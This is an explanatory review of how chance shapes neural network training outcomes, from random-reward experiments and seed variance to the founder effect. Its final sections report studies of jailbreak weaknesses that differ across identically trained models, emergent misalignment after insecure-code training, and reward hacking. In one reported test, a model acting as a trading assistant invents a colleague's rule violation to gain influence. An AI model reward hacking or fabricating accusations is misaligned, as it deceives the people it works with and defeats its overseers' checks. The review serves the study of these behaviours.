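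Each checkpoint generated four responses to each of 500 arithmetic word problems. Mao and colleagues assigned the rewards by coin toss, then trained both checkpoints on both sets of responses. They repeated this 16 times with new responses and rewards. In each repetition, the two checkpoints received identical responses, rewards and initial values for the small set of added weights that training adjusted. They did not use clipping. The table shows accuracy on 200 other problems after 500 updates, with medians and standard deviations calculated from the published scores.

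| Responses written by | Checkpoint trained | Start | Mean change, points | Median final score | Range of final scores | Standard deviation, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | Earlier | 2.5% | +0.6 | 2.75% | 0.5–9.5% | 2.5 |
| Earlier | Later | 13.5% | +4.5 | 11.5% | 1.5–80% | 21.2 |
| Later | Earlier | 2.5% | +2.9 | 4.5% | 0–14% | 4.0 |
| Later | Later | 13.5% | +13.7 | 19% | 10.5–57% | 16.3 |

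With the earlier checkpoint's responses, one run of the later checkpoint rose from 13.5% to 80%. But nine of the 16 runs got worse, and without the best run the mean gain was only 0.4 points. The later checkpoint's scores changed by an average of 13.6 points in either direction, compared with 1.75 for the earlier one. Of six comparisons planned in advance, only this one remained significant after correction for multiple tests. It shows that the later checkpoint changed more, but not that it was more likely to improve.

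The responses and accidental rewards were the same for both checkpoints, so they cannot explain the difference, but the scoring method might. The models often answered a problem, then invented and answered another, so the checker could pick up the wrong number. When Mao and colleagues ignored everything after the next "Question:", the earlier checkpoint's starting score rose from 2.5% to 41.5%, while the later one's was 14.5%.

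By this measure, the earlier checkpoint also changed a great deal. Its mean score fell to 28.8% with its own responses and to 21.2% with the later checkpoint's, while the later checkpoint's score rose to 38.4% and 39.3%. The two checkpoints clearly reacted differently to the same training, but the original scoring greatly understated how much the earlier one changed.

### Random tokens instead of questions

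Mao and colleagues also replaced the training questions with random tokens. The starting checkpoint came from the end of the same later training phase and scored 20.5%. In one condition, the random tokens followed an instruction to solve the mathematics problem and show the reasoning. In another, the whole prompt was random. The models wrote new responses as training went on, and Mao and colleagues tested the models on real problems. They did 32 runs in each of these conditions and another 32 with real questions.

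| Training prompt | Mean change, points | Standard deviation of final scores, points | Runs that gained over 10 points | Runs that ended at 5% or below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real questions | −6.6 | 19.1 | 3 | 15 |
| Instruction and random tokens | −3.0 | 16.2 | 4 | 8 |
| Random tokens only | −0.1 | 1.7 | 0 | 0 |

Final scores ranged from 0% to 68.5% with the instruction and from 14.5% to 23% without it. The added weights moved by a similar amount in both conditions, and slightly further without the instruction. The same amount of movement in weight space can therefore have very different effects on a particular skill. Prompts that call for mathematical reasoning probably produce updates that affect mathematical reasoning, even when there is no problem to solve.

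In every pair of runs with the same seed, the score changed more with the instruction than without it, which is strong evidence that the instruction made scores more variable. There were four large gains with the instruction and none without it, but this is weak evidence that the instruction made large gains more likely, because the difference could easily be due to chance. The two sets of random tokens also differed slightly, because Mao and colleagues removed digits and words such as "solve" only from the prompts without the instruction.

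Scores could change quickly and did not settle. In a similar condition that used unrelated exam questions, one run rose from 18.5% to 86.5% in the last 100 steps, while another reached 86% at step 300 and ended at 22.5%. Random updates can also erase behaviour that selection had produced. In a smaller experiment, Mao and colleagues rewarded correct answers for 50 steps, then assigned rewards by coin toss. Two of the five runs had reached 78.5% and 90.5% by step 100 but finished at 1% and 3%.

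### Separating drift, bias and readiness to change

These results reflect drift and two other influences. One is algorithmic bias, a shift that the training method produces in all the runs. The other is the starting model's readiness to change, which determines how strongly a given set of random updates affects its behaviour. As with label noise, the mean change across repeated runs estimates the bias, and the standard deviation estimates the drift. To compare readiness, researchers can train different models on the same responses and rewards, as Mao and colleagues did.

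When the later OLMo-2 checkpoint learned from the earlier one's responses, the mean gain of 4.5 points was smaller than its standard error of 5.3. These runs therefore show a lot of drift and no clear bias. When the later checkpoint learned from its own responses, the mean gain was 13.7 points with a standard error of 4.1, and 13 of the 16 runs improved. Drift alone would rarely produce such a consistent shift. This experiment did not use clipping, so clipping cannot have caused the shift.

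The bias may have a different direction in another version of the same model. In the 32 runs with real questions, the checkpoint from the end of the later phase got worse 25 times and better six times. That imbalance is suggestive, but it was no longer significant after Mao and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons.

The Qwen2.5-Math results look like a mixture of bias and drift. Training probably brought out abilities that the model already had, with chance affecting whether and when this happened in a given run. Drift alone would have spread the runs out, but the successful ones all reached about 70%.

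Changing the learning rate could help distinguish bias from drift. For plain gradient steps, the bias in the formula above is proportional to η², while the random change is proportional to η. Over the same number of steps, a learning rate ten times lower should therefore reduce the bias about a hundredfold and the spread between runs about tenfold. Oertell and colleagues' weaker results do not directly contradict those of Shao and colleagues, because their learning rate was only a fifth as high, their batches were smaller, their responses were shorter and their training questions were different.

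How readily a model changes depends on the task. *Mirage or Method?* concludes that surprising results such as gains from random rewards depend on whether the model can already solve the task in at least one of several attempts. The OLMo-2 results fit this only loosely. Mao and colleagues used random rewards to train 12 checkpoints from the later phase, with eight runs each, and the mean change ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points with no steady trend. Low starting scores also complicate comparisons, because a model that starts at 2.5% has almost no room to get worse.

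### Why the best run is misleading

Mao and colleagues often report the highest score among several runs. This is a reasonable way to show that a score is possible, but the highest score is a poor guide to the usual result and depends on the number of runs. In the 16 runs that included the rise to 80%, the average final score was 18%. The best of four runs picked at random from those 16 would average 42%, and the best of eight would average 60%. A researcher could therefore appear to improve the training method just by doing more runs.

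Picking the best run to report also brings back selection, because the researcher uses the correct answers to choose it, even if training ignores them. Mao and colleagues calculate that choosing one of eight runs adds at most three bits of information about correctness. One bit is still enough to choose between a run that scores 1% and one that scores 80%.

A graph of the highest score at each step can be even more misleading, because the scores may come from different runs and the curve can show steady improvement that no single run achieved. Of 96 runs from the later training phase, 35 scored at least 50% at some evaluation, but only 15 did so at the end. All 15 fell below 50% when the checker required the requested answer format, and 11 of them scored zero.

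Small numbers of runs can also create false differences between methods. In one comparison, five of 15 runs with four responses per question gained more than 10 points, while none of the 15 runs with eight responses did. In an earlier set of 1,224 runs with many settings, the success rate was 11.4% with four responses and 10.9% with eight.

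## How much trained models differ by chance

Unlike training on random rewards, ordinary training involves selection, and repeated runs show how much is still left to chance. Runs of a well-tuned training procedure usually reach almost the same average score, but the resulting models differ on many individual answers. On some skills, one model succeeds and another fails completely.

### Separating the sources of chance

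Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, list the main ways in which chance enters training:

- random initial weights
- the order of the training data
- random changes to the examples, such as mirroring an image
- random operations inside the network, such as dropout
- small differences in how the hardware and its software carry out calculations

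Seeds control everything on this list except the last item. Besides the varying order of additions, *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) mentions software that chooses its algorithms automatically as another source of variation. In one test by Summers and Dinneen, these effects changed the result of a single operation by 0.003%. When *Variance-Adaptive Muon* (2026) repeated eight language-model runs with the same seeds and settings, the final losses differed from those of the original runs by up to 0.0029.

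Summers and Dinneen trained a classifier that sorts small photographs into ten categories with about 90% accuracy. To separate the sources of variation, they gave each its own seed, then varied one seed over 100 runs with everything else fixed. For the hardware, they instead switched deterministic calculation on or off.

| What varied | Standard deviation of accuracy, points | Images on which two runs disagreed |
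|---|---|---|
| Initial weights | 0.23 | 10.7% |
| Data order | 0.25 | 10.6% |
| Random changes to images | 0.23 | 10.7% |
| Hardware calculations | 0.22 | 10.5% |
| All of these | 0.26 | 10.7% |

Each source produces nearly the whole spread on its own. If the sources made separate contributions, their variances would add up, and the last row would show a standard deviation of about 0.47 points.

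*Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in a language model with 300 million weights, trained for 16 passes over 200 million tokens of web text. The standard deviation of the loss was 0.0076 when only the initial weights varied, 0.0072 when only the data order varied, and 0.0082 when both did. If the two sources contributed independently, varying both would have given about 0.0105. Five runs per condition are too few to rule out independence, but the result agrees with the much larger experiment on images.

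Models with such small differences in loss can still differ greatly in what they have learned. Kim and colleagues also combined the predictions of several models that differed only in their seeds. Their fitted curves give a loss of about 3.60 for a single model and 3.34 for a combination of very many models. The improvement is about 30 times the standard deviation between runs. If every run had learned the same function, combining their predictions would not have helped.

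### How tiny differences grow

Training amplifies tiny differences, so one source of chance can produce nearly the whole spread. Summers and Dinneen changed a single weight of their classifier by the smallest amount the computer could represent, roughly one part in ten million. The changed network's accuracy differed from the original's by 0.2 percentage points after one pass through the data, 2.3 after two and 10.4 after three. When training ended after 500 passes, the two networks scored 90.1% and 90.0%. Over many runs, changes of this size produced nearly as much spread as all the other sources combined. Networks with a single layer did not show this effect, because their loss has only one minimum.

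In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) investigated when training is most sensitive to small changes. They copied a partly trained image classifier, slightly changed the copy's weights, and trained both networks with the same random choices, including data order. They then measured the loss along a straight line between the two final sets of weights. If the loss rises along this line, the networks ended in different valleys, so training must have passed what the "golden path" hypothesis calls a fork.

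At the start of training, changing one weight was enough to send the copy into a different valley. After only 0.5% of training, the same changes had much less effect. Halfway through, it took changes about a tenth as large as the initial weights to separate the networks. Kwok and colleagues also reordered the neurons of one network to match the other, but this did not lower the barrier between them. The two networks had therefore probably learned different functions, rather than the same function with the neurons in a different order.

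Summers and Dinneen found that training stays sensitive to random variation for much longer. When they held all sources of randomness fixed for the first 50 passes and varied them only afterward, the final spread in accuracy was nearly as large as with randomness from the start. The two experiments are compatible because Summers and Dinneen allowed random variation throughout the remaining 450 passes, whereas Kwok and colleagues made one small change. The earliest steps have the most influence on which valley a network reaches, but networks in the same valley can still answer individual examples differently, so later noise can change many of a network's answers.

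Fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further, is usually far more stable than training from random weights. But longer pretraining does not always add stability. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, on five tasks, starting from checkpoints saved after 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps of pretraining. On two of the tasks, the runs that started from the last checkpoint diverged most. Longer pretraining also made the language model OLMo less stable when they fine-tuned it on mathematics problems.

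### Harmless variation in test scores

Part of the spread in test scores comes from the choice of test images rather than the models. Jordan (2024), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, trained an image classifier 60,000 times with different seeds. Accuracy on the 10,000 test images averaged 94.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.15 points, and the best run beat the worst by 1.4 points. But when Jordan split the test images in half, the quarter of runs that scored best on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other.

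The explanation is that each run makes its own scattered mistakes. Let εᵢ be the share of runs that get image i wrong. If mistakes on different images are independent, the variance of the error rate on a test of n images is

(1/n²) Σ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ).

This formula closely matched the observed spread. In one pair of images, 36.2% of the runs classified the first correctly and 60.7% the second. If the two outcomes were independent, 22.0% of the runs would classify both correctly, and 21.8% did. Subtracting the formula's value from the observed variance gives an estimate of how much the runs would differ on an unlimited supply of similar images. The resulting standard deviation was only 0.03 points.

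The runs make mistakes on different images, which matters to anyone who relies on a particular answer. This variation is harmless only if average accuracy on familiar kinds of input is all that matters.

Jordan also found cases where the runs did differ in quality. After only four passes through the data, the estimated standard deviation of true accuracy was 0.52 points. For the larger version of BERT, it was 2.08 points across 1,000 fine-tuning runs, compared with 0.21 for the smaller version. Jordan trained 1,000 classifiers on ImageNet photographs and tested them on images unlike those in the training data. The variance in true accuracy was at least six times as large as on ordinary test images.

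### Language models with similar scores and different answers

In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) studied language models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, with ten seeds at each size. Each seed gave a model different initial weights and batches of data. Accuracy on multiple-choice tests was mostly consistent within each size, but two of the ten models with 410 million weights had spikes in their loss during training, and their scores fell. Statistics of their weights became abnormal long before the scores dropped. Even so, van der Wal and colleagues needed data from at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps to predict the final scores reliably.

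Models with similar scores often chose different answers. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two models agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Between models trained with different seeds, kappa was about 0.5 for most of training. On questions with four equally popular options, two models with that kappa would choose the same answer about 62% of the time.

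Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, used five of the ten seeds at each size to compare the probabilities that the models gave to every possible next token. They measured the difference with the KL divergence and found four phases:

- Until about step 16, all the models give nearly equal probability to every token.
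- From step 16 to step 256, they quickly become more alike as they learn how common each token is.
- From step 256 to about step 2,000, they quickly become less alike as they start to use the context.
- After that, they slowly become more alike again.

The loss fell during almost all of training, so the models became better at predicting text even while they diverged from one another. In the last phase, larger models converged faster, and the smallest hardly converged at all.

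Agreement also varied by word. By the end of training, the models largely agreed on frequent words and on function words such as "the" and "of". They agreed less on nouns, verbs and adjectives, and on rare tokens they were further apart than before training. Frequent words appear in almost every batch, so training moves every run towards the same probabilities for them. Rare words give training far fewer examples to learn from, which leaves more room for chance.

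There is less evidence for larger models, because few researchers can afford to repeat their training. *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026) notes that recent comparisons of training methods at 1 to 8 billion weights used a single run per method. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) trained a model with 1.3 billion weights using eight different seeds. The model's ability to predict text was relatively stable across seeds, but its accuracy on many benchmarks varied widely, even when the data order was fixed.

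*Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) used three seeds to test an extra training stage on a model with 3 billion weights. The stage raised the average score by 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points, but its effect on a grammar test ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points, so a single run could not have shown whether the stage helped or hurt performance on that test.

### Runs that split into two clusters

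Some skills are all-or-nothing, and chance can determine whether a model learns them. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) used this to explain emergent abilities, which are skills that seem to appear suddenly once models reach a certain size. They argue that what often changes with size is the probability of learning the skill, which rises gradually.

Researchers trained small language models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, with 200 random seeds for each model size. Models with one layer never learned to add the longer numbers, though they added shorter ones perfectly. At three layers, a cluster of successful runs suddenly appeared alongside the failures, and the share of successes then grew gradually with size. Someone who trained only one model of each size might see a sudden jump in accuracy, at a size that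 depended on the seed.

Zhao and colleagues could not afford to pretrain a large model hundreds of times, so they took Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has half a billion weights, and replaced its last attention layer and output layer with random weights. They then trained it on mixtures of news text and multiple-choice exam questions, using 80 different sets of random weights for each mixture.

| Share of exam questions in the data | Accuracy on exam questions |
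|---|---|
| 5% | near 0% in most runs |
| 10% | near 0% in one cluster of runs, 25% or more in the other |
| more than 20% | around 25% or more in all 80 runs |

Guessing among four options would score about 25%, so the runs near 0% had failed to answer in the required format. The runs in the upper cluster had learned the format, and some had also recovered part of the model's knowledge. Even 80 successes with no failures are consistent with a failure rate of up to about 4%.

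Accuracy can create artificial clusters because it counts an almost correct answer as wrong, so Zhao and colleagues also measured the loss on the exam questions. The two clusters remained. The overall training losses formed only one cluster, so developers who watched only the training loss could not have told which models had learned the format.

Runs can also split between two rules. In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained models to turn statements into questions. The models could learn the correct English rule, which depends on sentence structure, or a simpler one based on word order. The question examples fitted both rules, and other sentences in the data favoured one or the other. The models were then tested on sentences where the two rules give different answers. When 90% of the other sentences in the training data favoured the correct rule, three-layer models scored around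 70% and applied neither rule consistently. Most six-layer models scored 100%, but some scored 0%. The six-layer models therefore differed more from one another than the three-layer models did, even though each was more consistent.

*Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026) reports a similar split among agents trained with reinforcement learning. In the hardest setting, about 40% of runs ended with a score near 0.09 and 60% near 0.80, so the average of about 0.52 is far from both. The evidence for two clusters is suggestive but not conclusive, because there were only ten runs and the test for a second peak gave p = 0.07.

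How often training runs fail can depend strongly on the training method. In *Below the Noise Floor* (2026), small models learned partly by imitating a larger one. With one method, two of five runs scored below 50%, while two others scored above 80%. When imitation started later in training, all four runs scored between 79% and 86%.

### How far this resembles fixation

In Kimura's formula, the probability similarly changes smoothly even though each outcome is all-or-nothing. Suppose 50 individuals in a population of 1,000 carry a variant. The probability that the variant spreads to the whole population is 5% if it has no advantage, 63% with an advantage of 1%, 86% with 2% and 98% with 4%. The share of exam questions in the Qwen experiment acts like the size of the advantage, because a larger share pushes the model harder to learn the format, so more runs succeed.

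Model size may have a similar effect. Zhao and colleagues suggest that skills compete for limited capacity in small models and compete less in large ones. With 10% exam questions, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights learned the format consistently. But it trained for five passes over the data and the smaller model for only two, so size may not be the only reason. The addition experiment is better evidence that size matters.

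Unlike a population that has lost a variant, a run in the lower cluster might have succeeded with more training. The Qwen runs also started from different random weights, so they may be more like populations founded with different mixtures of variants than identical populations that drifted apart. To measure drift during training, researchers would need to start many runs from the same weights and vary only the data order.

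### How many runs a comparison needs

A researcher who compares two training methods with one run each may mistake luck for an improvement. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned language models to reason in Greek and tried to improve their accuracy with better data. They trained the same version of a Qwen model with 36 billion weights three times, changing only the random seed. The three runs scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%. This range of 7.7 points was larger than the effect of any change to the data or training method they had measured.

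They calculated the number of runs needed per method, n, with the standard formula

n ≈ 2((1.96 + 1.28)σ/Δ)²,

where σ is the standard deviation between runs and Δ is the true difference between the methods. The constants correspond to a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 90% chance of detecting a real difference. With σ = 4.4 points, a difference of 6.3 points requires about 11 runs per method, and a difference of 3.2 points requires about 40. Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of runs.

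Three runs give only a rough estimate of σ. Kirouane and Petrocheilos put its 95% confidence interval at 2.3 to 27.7 points, so detecting the larger difference could take from 3 to about 400 runs per method. The formula also assumes that results follow a bell curve. Two scores near 76% and one near 69% may instead reflect an occasional failure, and estimating how often runs fail would then be more useful than comparing averages.

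The low-scoring run left out the requested final answer line in 41% of cases, compared with 10% and 3% for the other two. Part of its failure was therefore due to formatting, as in Zhao and colleagues' experiment.

Other behaviour was much more stable. All three runs almost always reasoned in Greek, and the typical length of their reasoning varied only between 132 and 152 words. A behaviour that is already close to 100% has little room to vary, so the similar lengths are stronger evidence of stability. The number of runs needed therefore depends on the behaviour as well as the model. The 3-billion-weight model's average gain was almost the same with every seed, so a few runs were enough to detect that gain, but not the effect on grammar.

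### Why averages are more reproducible than rare behaviour

Jordan proves that the variance of the true error rate between runs equals the average covariance between errors on two randomly chosen inputs, which helps explain this pattern. Covariance measures whether the errors tend to occur in the same runs. If each run makes its own scattered mistakes, the covariance is near zero and all the runs have almost the same error rate. The error rate can vary greatly when a single learned rule determines the answers to many inputs, because the errors then occur together. For example, whether a run learns the answer format affects every question in the test.

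A rule that matters only for rare inputs can vary just as much between runs while barely affecting average accuracy. Suppose half of all runs learn a rule that makes them fail on one type of input, while the other half always handle it correctly. If every test input is of this type, accuracy has a standard deviation of 50 percentage points across runs. If only one input in 10,000 is of this type, the rule contributes a standard deviation of just 0.005 points, much less than the 0.03 points that Jordan estimated for ordinary image classifiers. The split between runs would not be detectable from their average accuracy.

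The training loss is also an average, so a mistake on one input in 10,000 adds little to it. Training therefore selects only weakly against that mistake, unless the rule that causes it also affects common inputs. A rule that matters only for inputs outside the training data has no direct effect on the loss. To find such differences, researchers need to test several runs on inputs chosen to reveal them, whether they are studying grammar or the refusal of harmful requests.

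## Safety-relevant behaviour across repeated training runs

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, and some users try to get around this training with specially written prompts called jailbreaks. Researchers usually test resistance to jailbreaks on a single trained model. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, investigated whether a second model trained in the same way on the same data would fail on the same prompts. They found that the two models shared many weaknesses, but each also had some of its own.

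### Refusals in 150 language models

Chang and colleagues started with 75 base models, which had learned only to predict text. Each had a billion weights and had trained on 100 billion tokens. They came from 25 data recipes, or ways of choosing and filtering the training text, with three pretraining seeds per recipe. Every base model then went through the same post-training, which teaches a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. This was done with two post-training seeds per base model, which changed only the order of the examples, making 150 models in total.

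Each model answered each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times, and an automatic classifier identified the refusals. A model's non-refusal rate on a prompt is the share of its 20 responses to that prompt that were not refusals. If two models fail on the same prompts, their rates are strongly correlated.

Twenty responses give only a rough estimate of a rate, so even two identical models would not correlate perfectly. To correct for this, Chang and colleagues divided the correlation between two models by √(ρ₁ρ₂), where ρ₁ and ρ₂ are the models' reliabilities. A model's reliability is the correlation expected between two separate sets of 20 responses from it. In one group of 12 models, reliabilities ranged from 0.935 to 0.953, and the correction raised the average correlation between copies of the same base model from 0.930 to 0.984.

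In the table, a prompt "reliably works" on a model if the model fails to refuse it at least nine times in ten.

| What two models share | Corrected correlation | Chance that a prompt that reliably works on one also does on the other |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.984 | 75.0% |
| Data recipe, but not pretraining seed | 0.811 | 60.9% |
| Neither | 0.779 | 58.7% |

Changing the pretraining seed lowered the correlation by 0.173, and also changing the data recipe lowered it by only another 0.032. The order was the same in all 25 recipes. Chang and colleagues also found the seed effect in models with 150 and 300 million weights, and when they used different safety data. Two of them labelled 1,200 responses by hand, and these labels showed a similar gap.

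Even models that shared only their size and post-training had a correlation of 0.779, because some prompts work on almost every model and others on almost none. Many of the prompts combined one of 91 standard templates with one of 300 harmful requests. When Chang and colleagues removed the average effect of each template and each request, the gap in correlation between copies of one base model and models from different seeds widened from 0.210 to 0.525. Whether a particular combination did unusually well or badly therefore depended much more on the pretraining run than a template's general strength did.

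Results from testing one model may not hold for the next. The most effective template stayed the same in 67% of model pairs when only the post-training seed changed, but in 27% when the pretraining seed changed. A model's pattern of failures was also distinctive enough to identify its base model. Chang and colleagues matched one post-trained copy of each base model to the other copy with the most similar pattern, and all 75 matches were correct. With only 50 randomly chosen prompts, 98% were correct.

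The data affected how often a model failed more than it affected which prompts the model failed on. The recipe explained 49% of the variance in the overall non-refusal rate, the base model within a recipe 32%, and the post-training seed 19%. These estimates are imprecise. The 95% intervals are 12–70% for the recipe and 16–59% for the base model, so the recipe may not be the larger influence. A researcher who compared two recipes using one model of each would rank them wrongly 23% of the time, if the correct ranking is taken from the average of all six models per recipe.

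The classifier missed many refusals, and checking its labels lowered the estimated average non-refusal rate from 53% to 28%. All the models came from one family and had at most a billion weights, so the size of the gap in much larger models is unknown.

### Repeating a run with the same seed

Chang and colleagues pretrained one of the base models twice more with its original seed. All three runs started from identical weights and used the data in the same order, but rounding differences made their weights diverge at the first step. By the end of training, the first rerun was 94% as far from the original in weight space as a run with a different seed.

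After post-training, models from these three runs, which shared a seed, had an average correlation of 0.844. With the same recipe, the correlation was 0.985 between copies of one base model and 0.814 between models from different seeds, so sharing a seed closed less than a fifth of the gap. Sharing only the initial weights or only the data order made no detectable difference. On harmless prompts, which models sometimes refuse by mistake, runs with the same seed agreed slightly less than runs with different seeds.

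Post-training was far more repeatable. When Chang and colleagues repeated it with the same base model and seed but split the work differently among the processors, the corrected correlation was above 0.999. This agrees with Kwok and colleagues' finding that fine-tuning is usually more stable than training from random weights. A developer who wants to reproduce a model's particular weaknesses therefore needs the base model itself, not just its seed and data.

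### The founder effect

Biologists see a similar pattern, called the founder effect, when a few individuals start a new population. The founders carry only a sample of the variants in the old population, and their descendants inherit whatever was unusual about that sample.

Suppose 10% of a large population carries a variant, and ten haploid individuals colonise an island. The probability that none of them carries the variant is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. If none does, the variant stays absent from the island until mutation or migration brings it back, however large the new population grows. If two or three founders carry it, the variant starts at a frequency of 20% or 30% on the island. The ten founders keep 90% of the original diversity on average, so a founding event can change variant frequencies considerably with little loss of diversity.

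In Chang and colleagues' experiment, the base model corresponds to the founder and the post-trained models to its descendants. A developer who pretrains one model and builds every later version on it has sampled only one of the models that the same data could have produced. As the founder effect predicts, these versions will share accidental features, and testing more of them will reveal little about what another pretraining run would have produced.

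The founder effect describes less well how the accidental features arise. Founders differ from the old population because of a single draw from existing variants. The three pretraining runs with the same seed started out identical and gradually diverged during training, more like identical populations that evolve apart before one member of each founds a colony.

Inheritance here is also less direct than genetic inheritance. Base models have had no safety training, so their post-trained descendants cannot simply copy refusals from them. The descendants probably inherit features that affect how safety training generalises to requests outside its data. Chang and colleagues removed test prompts that overlapped with the post-training data, so selection could affect refusals on the remaining prompts only through this kind of generalisation. The matching test covered only copies given the same examples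 in a different order, so longer or very different post-training might erase more of the inheritance.

### Equally capable agents with different goals

Chance can also affect what an agent pursues. In a small reinforcement learning experiment, researchers trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line in a simple maze, changing only the seed, which set the initial weights and the order of the levels. They then gave each agent a choice between a green line, which had the right shape, and a yellow gem, which had the right colour. Some agents consistently went to the line and others to the gem, although both groups navigated equally well.

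The agents did not need to distinguish between these goals during training, because the target was always both yellow and a line. They saw images as separate red, green and blue values. Yellow is a mixture of red and green, so an agent could find the target using only the red values or only the green ones. The values an agent relied on partly explained its later choices.

The environment also affected these choices. With a red line instead of a green one, most agents went to the yellow gem. The maze's background textures contained unequal amounts of red and green. When the researchers trained 100 new agents with black backgrounds, the difference between the red-line and green-line tests disappeared. The background therefore influenced how common each choice was, and the seed helped determine what a particular agent chose.

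The researchers also trained 512 agents to reach a white line. Only one remained fully capable but went to a white gem instead of a yellow line. A single case gives a very uncertain estimate, and the true frequency could be anywhere from about 0.005% to 1.1%. If it is one in 512, a developer who trains five agents has about a 1% chance of seeing such an agent.

### Runs and samples

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same model may refuse a request once and comply the next time. Chang and colleagues cite a study in which changing the sampling seed and settings altered a model's safety decision on about a quarter of prompts. Researchers can average out this variation by testing the model more times, but that does not remove the variation between training runs.

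Let σ_run be the standard deviation of a behaviour's true rate between runs, and σ_sample the standard deviation of a single response within a run. With R runs and n responses from each, the variance of the estimated average rate is

σ_run²/R + σ_sample²/(Rn).

Suppose a behaviour has an average rate of 40% across training runs, with a standard deviation of 10 points between runs. Testing one run with 100 responses estimates the average with a typical error of 11 points. Testing that run with 10,000 responses only lowers the error to 10 points. Testing five runs with 20 responses each lowers it to about 6.6 points, with still only 100 responses in total.

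Mendi and Bent (2026) ran into this problem in *Why2Speak*, a study of whether a model's written reasoning affects its decisions. The question matters to anyone who monitors a model by reading its reasoning. Mendi and Bent trained a model with 8 billion weights to decide when to speak in a group conversation. To measure the effect of the reasoning, they either replaced all of it with neutral filler or kept only the first half, and counted how often the decision changed in each case. The dependence gap is the rate with filler minus the rate with half the reasoning. In the original model, these rates were 40.3% and 27.7%, for a gap of +0.126. A positive gap means that the content of the reasoning helps preserve the decision.

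Mendi and Bent then trained the model with two different rewards, using three seeds for each. One rewarded only correct decisions, and the other added a bonus if the decision depended on the reasoning.

| Reward | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | +0.046 | −0.070 | +0.110 |
| Correct decisions that depend on the reasoning | +0.080 | +0.110 | +0.063 |

With the first reward, the effect changed sign between seeds, even though each result was statistically significant on its own. The significance tests treated the test questions as independent observations, so they showed that each trained model would probably behave the same way on similar questions, but not that another run would produce a similar model. The average gap was 0.056 higher with the bonus, which is only about one standard error when each run counts as one observation. Mendi and Bent therefore concluded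 that researchers should compare rewards across runs, not across test questions.

### Emergent misalignment from one seed to another

Emergent misalignment is the spread of bad behaviour from a narrow training task to unrelated situations. In the first reported case, from 2025, researchers trained GPT-4o to write insecure code, and it began to express a wish to harm people. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, tested how reliably this happens in 12 open models with 4 to 671 billion weights. They trained each model on insecure code and, for comparison, on secure code, with two seeds. They scored 720 completions per trained model for alignment on a scale from 0 to 10. The table shows how much lower the score was after training on insecure code, for the five models with a significant effect on at least one seed.

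| Model | First seed | Second seed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.99, not significant | 2.06 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 1.34, not significant | 2.29 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 0.34, not significant | 1.00 |

Only the first two models became misaligned on both seeds by this test. But a significant result on one seed and not the other does not prove that the seeds differ. The first seed's effect on DeepSeek-V3.1-Base was not significant, yet it was larger than the significant effect on Qwen3-235B. The second seed had the larger effect in all five models, which could be a coincidence or come from a data order that the models shared.

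The timing of misalignment varied between runs in one of the two consistent cases. Schreiber and Goldstein looked for the last saved checkpoint before misalignment became detectable. In both runs of DeepSeek-V3.1 it was at step 8 of 40. In Qwen3-235B it was at step 24 with one seed, when the model had learned 97% of the coding task, and at step 12 with the other, when it had learned 75%. A developer who used a safe stopping point from one run could therefore stop too late in another.

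Some apparent differences between runs are only sampling noise. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice, using several learning-rate schedules. They looked for pairs of runs in which one had learned the advice at least as well as the other but was less misaligned. The largest such difference in misalignment shrank steadily as they tested the models on more responses, so they found no good evidence that any schedule led to a safer solution. Misalignment depended mainly on how well the model had learned the training data, as one would expect if selection produced it. However, they varied the schedule rather than comparing many seeds, so they did not directly measure variation due to chance.

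### Misalignment after reward hacking

Reward hacking means getting a high reward through a flaw in how the reward is calculated, without doing the intended task. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported that models which learned to reward hack in coding tasks also became misaligned elsewhere. At the UK AI Security Institute, Golechha, Black and Bloom repeated the experiment with open models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026).

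In one version, four models first trained on documents describing the flaws, then underwent reinforcement learning with two seeds per model. Both Olmo models learned to exploit the flaws with both seeds, while neither GPT-OSS model learned to with either seed. Whether a model learned to exploit the flaws therefore depended more on the model than on the seed.

The resulting misalignment was less repeatable. In one test, a model acting as a trading assistant could invent a rule violation by a human colleague to increase its own influence. The 7-billion-weight Olmo model did so in 65% of cases with one seed and 39% with the other. When the prompt also described the flaws, the rates were 44% and 71%. For the 32-billion-weight model, the rates without these descriptions were 25% and 15%. If each rate came from 100 responses, the two differences in the smaller model would be about four standard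 errors, too large for sampling noise alone. The difference in the larger model would be less than two standard errors, so sampling noise could explain it. Golechha and colleagues chose by hand which checkpoint of each run to test, and this could have added to the differences.

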